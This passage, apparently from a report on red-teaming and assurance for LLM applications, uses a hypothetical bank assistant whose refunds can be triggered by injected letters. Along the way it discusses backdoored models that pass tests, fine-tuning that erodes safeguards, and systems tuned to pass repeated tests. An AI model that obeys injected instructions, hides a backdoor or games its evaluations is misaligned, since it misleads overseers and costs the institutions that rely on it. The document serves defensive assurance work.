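To test for over-reliance, the bank could plant wrong recommendations in the clerks' queue at random times and set the refund code to block any resulting payments. It would then compare the share of planted errors that clerks catch in the first month and in the sixth. If the true share fell from 90% to 70%, about 60 planted errors in each month would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The bank should tell clerks that it plants errors, though not when, and knowing this may make them more careful. The test would still give better evidence about over-reliance than any number of attacks on the chat window.

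Testers have nothing comparable to plant when the harm is loss of human service. The bank can track how long customers wait for a person and how many give up, but it gets those figures only after it has cut the staff. Majumdar and colleagues' early questions are most useful here because they come while managers can still change the plan, and keeping a phone line open costs far less than hiring and training people again.

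## Test reports as assurance for buyers, certifiers and regulators

Suppose the bank offers to license its assistant to a credit union, which asks whether the product is secure. The bank has good evidence on file from the retest of its repair. The original letter failed every time, and although new letters still worked on the model in 4 of 50 attempts, the refund code blocked the payments. But the full report describes working attacks, so the bank won't send it to outsiders. It sends a shorter document instead, and later documents are shorter still. The wording in this table is invented.

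| Document | What it contains | What the reader can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The retest above, the method and a list of what the contract excluded | Only what the testers themselves didn't examine |
| Summary letter | "An independent firm tested the assistant in March and found one medium-severity issue, since fixed" | New letters still fool the model 8% of the time, and the refund code stops the payments |
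| Security questionnaire | "Independent penetration test in the past 12 months: yes" | What the testers attacked, and whether they found anything |
| Certificate | The bank's name, a standard and an expiry date | Whether anyone tried a letter at all |
| Regulatory filing | "We subject our AI systems to regular adversarial testing" | Which systems, how often and with what result |

Every entry is true, but the summary letter omits a risk that one line of the full report describes. The credit union plans to connect the assistant to its own refund code. If that code pays whatever the model requests, about one in twelve of the new letters will take money from the credit union.

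Another reason the "yes" in the questionnaire is weak evidence is that nearly every vendor can give it. Suppose 90% of vendors with an acceptable product and 80% of those with a risky one have bought a test in the past year. A buyer who puts the probability of a risky product at 50% should then lower it only to 47% after a "yes".

The later documents can also add information. A certifier may have checked controls that the testers never saw, and an executive who signs a false filing may face penalties. But neither replaces the missing line about the refund code.

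### Three claims about false assurance

People who warn about false assurance often combine three claims: test reports support only narrow conclusions, readers draw broader ones, and someone is harmed as a result. There is strong evidence for the first claim, little for the second and even less for the third.

On statistical grounds alone, most reports of clean results can support only weak claims. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) go further in *Security practices in AI development*, arguing that developers can't produce dependable safety guarantees even by repeating red teaming and retraining several times. They borrow an argument about ordinary software. A program with thirty independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion possible paths, so testers run a sample and infer the rest. That inference depends on an assumption about how errors are distributed among the untested paths, which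 nobody can check. A language model accepts far more inputs than such a program, and one with a hidden backdoor may behave well throughout the tests. The argument is most convincing for attacks, because attackers, unlike ordinary users, look for inputs that the sample missed.

The claim that readers draw broader conclusions comes mainly from CSET's account of a December 2024 workshop of people from universities, government and companies. According to the account, red teaming indicates how a model might fail, but people often treat that indication as a guarantee. For example, a company that promises to "red-team this AI model for safety" is promising a measurement, but many listeners take this as a promise that the model will be safe. The participants were well placed to notice this mistake, but the account doesn't report how many readers make it, or which ones.

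Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope. The warning is plausible but not an observed result, and it comes from the head of an audit firm that sells accredited assessments.

Even specialists can overrate a test. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) includes a guest article by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, a company that tests AI applications. The article states that about 10,000 prompts per risk category are needed to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. But 10,000 independent prompts would catch such a failure only 63% of the time (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. One error doesn't show that specialists often make this mistake, but a purchasing manager is unlikely to be more careful with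 the numbers than a testing company.

No published study seems to have examined how buyers read test reports on LLM applications. An experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign purchasing staff to read either the full report or the summary letter, then ask whether they would connect the assistant to a refund system that has no checks of its own. If 40% of those with the full report and 55% of those with the letter said yes, a study with about 175 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

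Showing that over-reading test reports causes harm would also require evidence that a reader saw the assurance, relied on it and did something they would not otherwise have done, and that the harm followed from that decision. A buyer who trusts test reports too much may still choose better products than one who ignores them, because companies that pay for tests may take more care in general.

### The Paradox.ai case

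Paradox.ai makes a chatbot that screens job applicants for large employers, including many McDonald's restaurants. In June 2025, two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, got into one of its test accounts by guessing the password "123456". From there they found a flaw in a web interface that let them read other people's chats with the bot. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025), the weakness exposed 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) states that the researchers downloaded only seven chat records, five of which contained applicants' details, and that no one else had used the account. Both figures can be correct, because the researchers could have read far more records than they downloaded.

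In February 2019, the company announced that it had passed an audit against ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It also commissioned penetration tests, and it acknowledges that none of them found the problem.

The scope of those tests is not public. The testers may have missed the account, or it may have been excluded. The audits are also hard to judge. Nobody had logged into the account since 2019, so it may have been created after the period the auditors examined. Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security that it did not hold contractors to its internal security standards at the time of the audit, which suggests that the certificates described only part of its operations. Yet an expert quoted by Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine,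 said that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 themselves describe the missing processes, which included a regular review to disable dormant accounts.

The case therefore shows that a serious flaw can survive audits and repeated pentests. It doesn't show that reading too much into them caused harm, because nothing indicates that McDonald's or any other customer relied on them, and the researchers reported the flaw before any thief is known to have used it. The case also shows the danger of testing only the chat. Carroll and Curry needed no prompt injection, and a red team that spent a month on the chatbot would probably not have tried the login page.

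### The testers' reply

Testers can reply that a report is honest if it states its scope, dates and exclusions, and that anyone who reads more into it is responsible for the mistake. Desai similarly asks assessors to communicate their scope, limitations and material findings clearly enough for boards, regulators and customers to judge how much to trust the results.

The reply works for the full report, because the bank agreed the scope and can read the exclusions. It works less well for the summary letter. The testing firm usually writes that letter and charges for it, knowing that the bank will show it to people who can't see the report and so can't allow for limits the letter omits. Two more sentences would have protected the credit union: "New letters still led the model to request refunds in 4 of 50 attempts. The bank's refund code stopped the payments." The firm's contract could also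 require the bank to share the letter only in full.

After that, the bank is also responsible for how it answers the questionnaire, and the credit union for whether it asks a follow-up question.

A firm that writes frank pentest letters may lose clients to one that writes flattering ones, though both kinds of letter may be accurate. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and accept independent review of their work. A firm's objectivity deserves particular scrutiny if it helped design the controls it assesses. A shared standard for the minimum content of pentest letters would help more than relying on each firm's integrity, because no firm would then lose business by including the exclusions.

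### How results age

A test result describes the system that the testers attacked, and the bank may soon change parts of it. Suppose the bank tests the assistant in March. In April the developers reword the system prompt, in May the supplier retires the model, in June the assistant gains a tool for changing customers' addresses, and in July the bank adds an archive of old letters to the document search. The answer in the questionnaire remains "yes" until the following March. By then, a thief may be able to use the address tool to have someone else's new card sent to a different address. The testers could not have tried this attack because the tool didn't exist when they tested.

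Changes that look harmless can undo tested safeguards. Spelda and Stritecky cite experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, broke a model's safeguards with fewer than 100 examples. Fine-tuning on entirely benign examples could also weaken them. If the bank fine-tuned its model on polite old conversations to improve its tone, it might therefore lose some of the protection that the supplier's red team had tested. Suppliers can also change a model quickly for all users, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

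The problem at Paradox.ai was an old test account whose password the company never updated after raising its password standards. An auditor could not have learned about this exception from the new password policy.

Even if the bank changes nothing, attackers will learn new techniques. Testers also have difficulty keeping up. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

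The usual remedy is to test continuously. The UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO, 2025) advises public bodies that testing is not a one-off step, and provides guidance for every phase from planning to monitoring after release. Suppose the bank changes its assistant every week, and each change has a 2% chance of reopening the repaired flaw. The flaw then has a 65% chance of reopening at least once in a year (1 − 0.98⁵²). If a retest always detects a reopened flaw, the flaw stays open for an average of about 26 weeks with annual testing and six or seven weeks with quarterly testing. With automated tests after every change, the developers can catch it before release.

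However, repeating stored tests mainly catches old flaws that return. It doesn't reveal attacks that nobody has stored, and developers who see the same tests every week may adjust the assistant to pass them. It also doesn't turn red teaming into risk monitoring, which CSET treats as a different activity because a red-team exercise captures the state of a model at one moment. For example, the bank's clerks could stop opening files between two tests, and the assistant could still pass both.

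The bank could also make its results expire when the system changes, not only on a fixed date. The summary letter would list the model version, system prompt, connected tools and document sources, and the bank would tell the credit union when it changed any of them. This costs much less than a new test, and the credit union would know when to ask for one.

### What laws, certificates and audits ask for

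The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing only from developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act doesn't require proof that a model is safe, although Spelda and Stritecky cite it as an example of policymakers demanding guarantees.

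This duty may fall on the bank's supplier, but not on the bank. The supplier must describe its adversarial testing in its documentation for the EU's AI Office. It doesn't have to give that description to companies that build on its model, so the bank may have to rely on whatever the supplier publishes. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds that developers should have independent outside evaluators test these models. It allows exceptions if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Neither the article nor the code requires anyone to attack the bank's refund tool.

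The Act's rules for high-risk applications, which do not yet apply, would suit the bank's problem better. They require tests against metrics and thresholds that the company sets beforehand. They would cover an assistant that assesses whether customers are creditworthy, but probably not one that only refunds fees.

Some US states have passed laws that reward testing without requiring it. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered a similar defence to companies that also corrected the violation and followed a recognised risk framework. The legislature postponed that law before it took effect.

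The Texas defence protects a company whose testing finds a violation, so the bank couldn't use a clean report to claim the defence. This sensibly encourages companies to choose testers who are likely to find violations. But the law mainly prohibits deliberate misuse of AI, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. A stranger's letter that triggers a refund would not normally violate it, so the defence gives the bank little reason to test for that kind of attack.

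Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023, covers how a company manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An auditor can confirm, without sending the assistant any messages, that the bank has a sound process for deciding what to test.

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a standard for certifying AI agents themselves. According to Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents, and agents are tested every quarter. AIUC provides the technical evaluations, while partner firms audit the company seeking certification. BSI, the British standards body, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, so an auditor named on a certificate may not have done any adversarial testing.

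The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entry in its public registry, and promises that this will make it easier to assess how trustworthy their agents are. A trustmark that depends on quarterly attacks is better evidence than a "yes" in a questionnaire. But the credit union should still ask for the latest quarterly results and ask whether any scenario placed instructions in a letter while a refund tool was connected, because even thousands of general scenarios may include none that resembles the bank's problem.

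In October 2026, AIUC formed a partnership with the AICPA, the US accountants' body that maintains SOC 2. The two organisations describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Buyers should distrust the word "comprehensive", just as they should distrust a red-teaming vendor's promise of complete coverage. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria, and the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

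The newest promise of outside assurance is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six developers of leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties.

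In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, so an auditor who starts on 1 January may have no agreed standard to audit against. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

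If the bank's supplier is among the six, the bank may soon learn that the supplier has an auditor, but that won't show whether the controls work. The audit also won't cover the bank's own instructions, documents or tools.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore has tried a more direct approach, in which outside firms test finished applications. In February 2025, a Singapore government agency and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to use at least one language or multimodal model and be live or intended for release. The testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the application, not just its underlying model.

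One of the pairs closely resembles the bank and its testers. The consultancy PwC tested a tool at Standard Chartered that drafts emails to wealthy clients for the bank's relationship managers. PwC looked for invented statements, missing content, inconsistent results and breaches of internal rules. The tool's drafts go through a manager before reaching the client, whereas the other bank's assistant pays small refunds by itself.

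Across the pilot, most deployers were more interested in accuracy and robustness than in attacks. Many engagements took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks. The participants spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left for the tests, and most testers used only a few hundred cases, about as many as the bank's testers. Two used tens or even hundreds of thousands of cases.

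Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding suitable test data. Standard benchmarks rarely matched an application's purpose, and historical records often needed new labels from experts. Confidentiality and security rules also limited some testers' access to system prompts, or even to the application itself.

The most useful lesson for the bank is to test the application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up examinations. The testing firm Softserve compared the facts that the model had extracted with an expert's version, then ran those facts through the fixed decision tree behind the medical guideline. If a recommendation was wrong, Softserve could tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The bank could similarly record the model's refund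 request separately from the refund code's decision, a distinction its summary letter left out.

The report also warns against relying on average scores. If a measure of summary quality gives every fact equal weight, a summary of a colonoscopy report could score well even if it omits the number of polyps, which may be essential.

The pilot leaves a large gap in the evidence about assurance because its organisers sought no access to the test results. That probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also means outsiders can't learn how often the applications failed, whether the deployers repaired them, or whether the tests predicted later problems. One aim was to raise awareness of how outside testing can build trust, but the pilot didn't measure whether readers trusted the right applications. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the participants ask for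 an accreditation framework to make testing more consistent. The programme became a permanent "sandbox" in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), so it could still collect results if the participants agreed.

### A limited role in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It breaks a main claim into supporting claims and provides evidence for each. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long written safety cases for regulators. For an LLM application, the format prevents readers from treating a red-team result as the whole argument.

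The bank's main claim could be that strangers' letters can't cost it more than $20,000 before someone stops the payments.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The refund code never pays more than $20 automatically | Code review, and forbidden requests sent directly to the code | The limit on losses fails |
| It pays at most 500 automatic refunds a day | The same | The limit fails |
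| The fraud team stops an unusual pattern within two days | Unannounced drills with test accounts | Losses continue at up to $10,000 a day |
| The model rarely requests an undeserved refund | Red-team attempts, including 4 successes in 50 with the new letters | Losses become more likely, but the limit still holds |

The $20,000 comes from 500 refunds a day, at $20 each, for two days. The red team's attempts on the model help the bank estimate how often a letter will reach the refund code, but they don't affect the $20,000 figure. The main claim would still be true even if that estimate were optimistic.

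The credit union would learn more from this table than from any certificate. The evidence in the first three rows concerns the bank's code and staff, so the credit union would have to produce its own. Only the evidence in the last row would also apply to the credit union, and only for the version of the assistant that was tested.

A safety case can create false assurance. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The accident is stronger evidence than the Paradox.ai case that misplaced assurance can cause harm, though it comes from a very different field.

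The bank can reduce this risk by asking people who didn't write its safety case to try to disprove it. At the start of the next engagement, it could give the testers the table and ask which row would be easiest to disprove. They might well choose to test the fraud team instead of the model, by sending forty small refunds to one test account on a Friday evening and seeing whether anyone calls.
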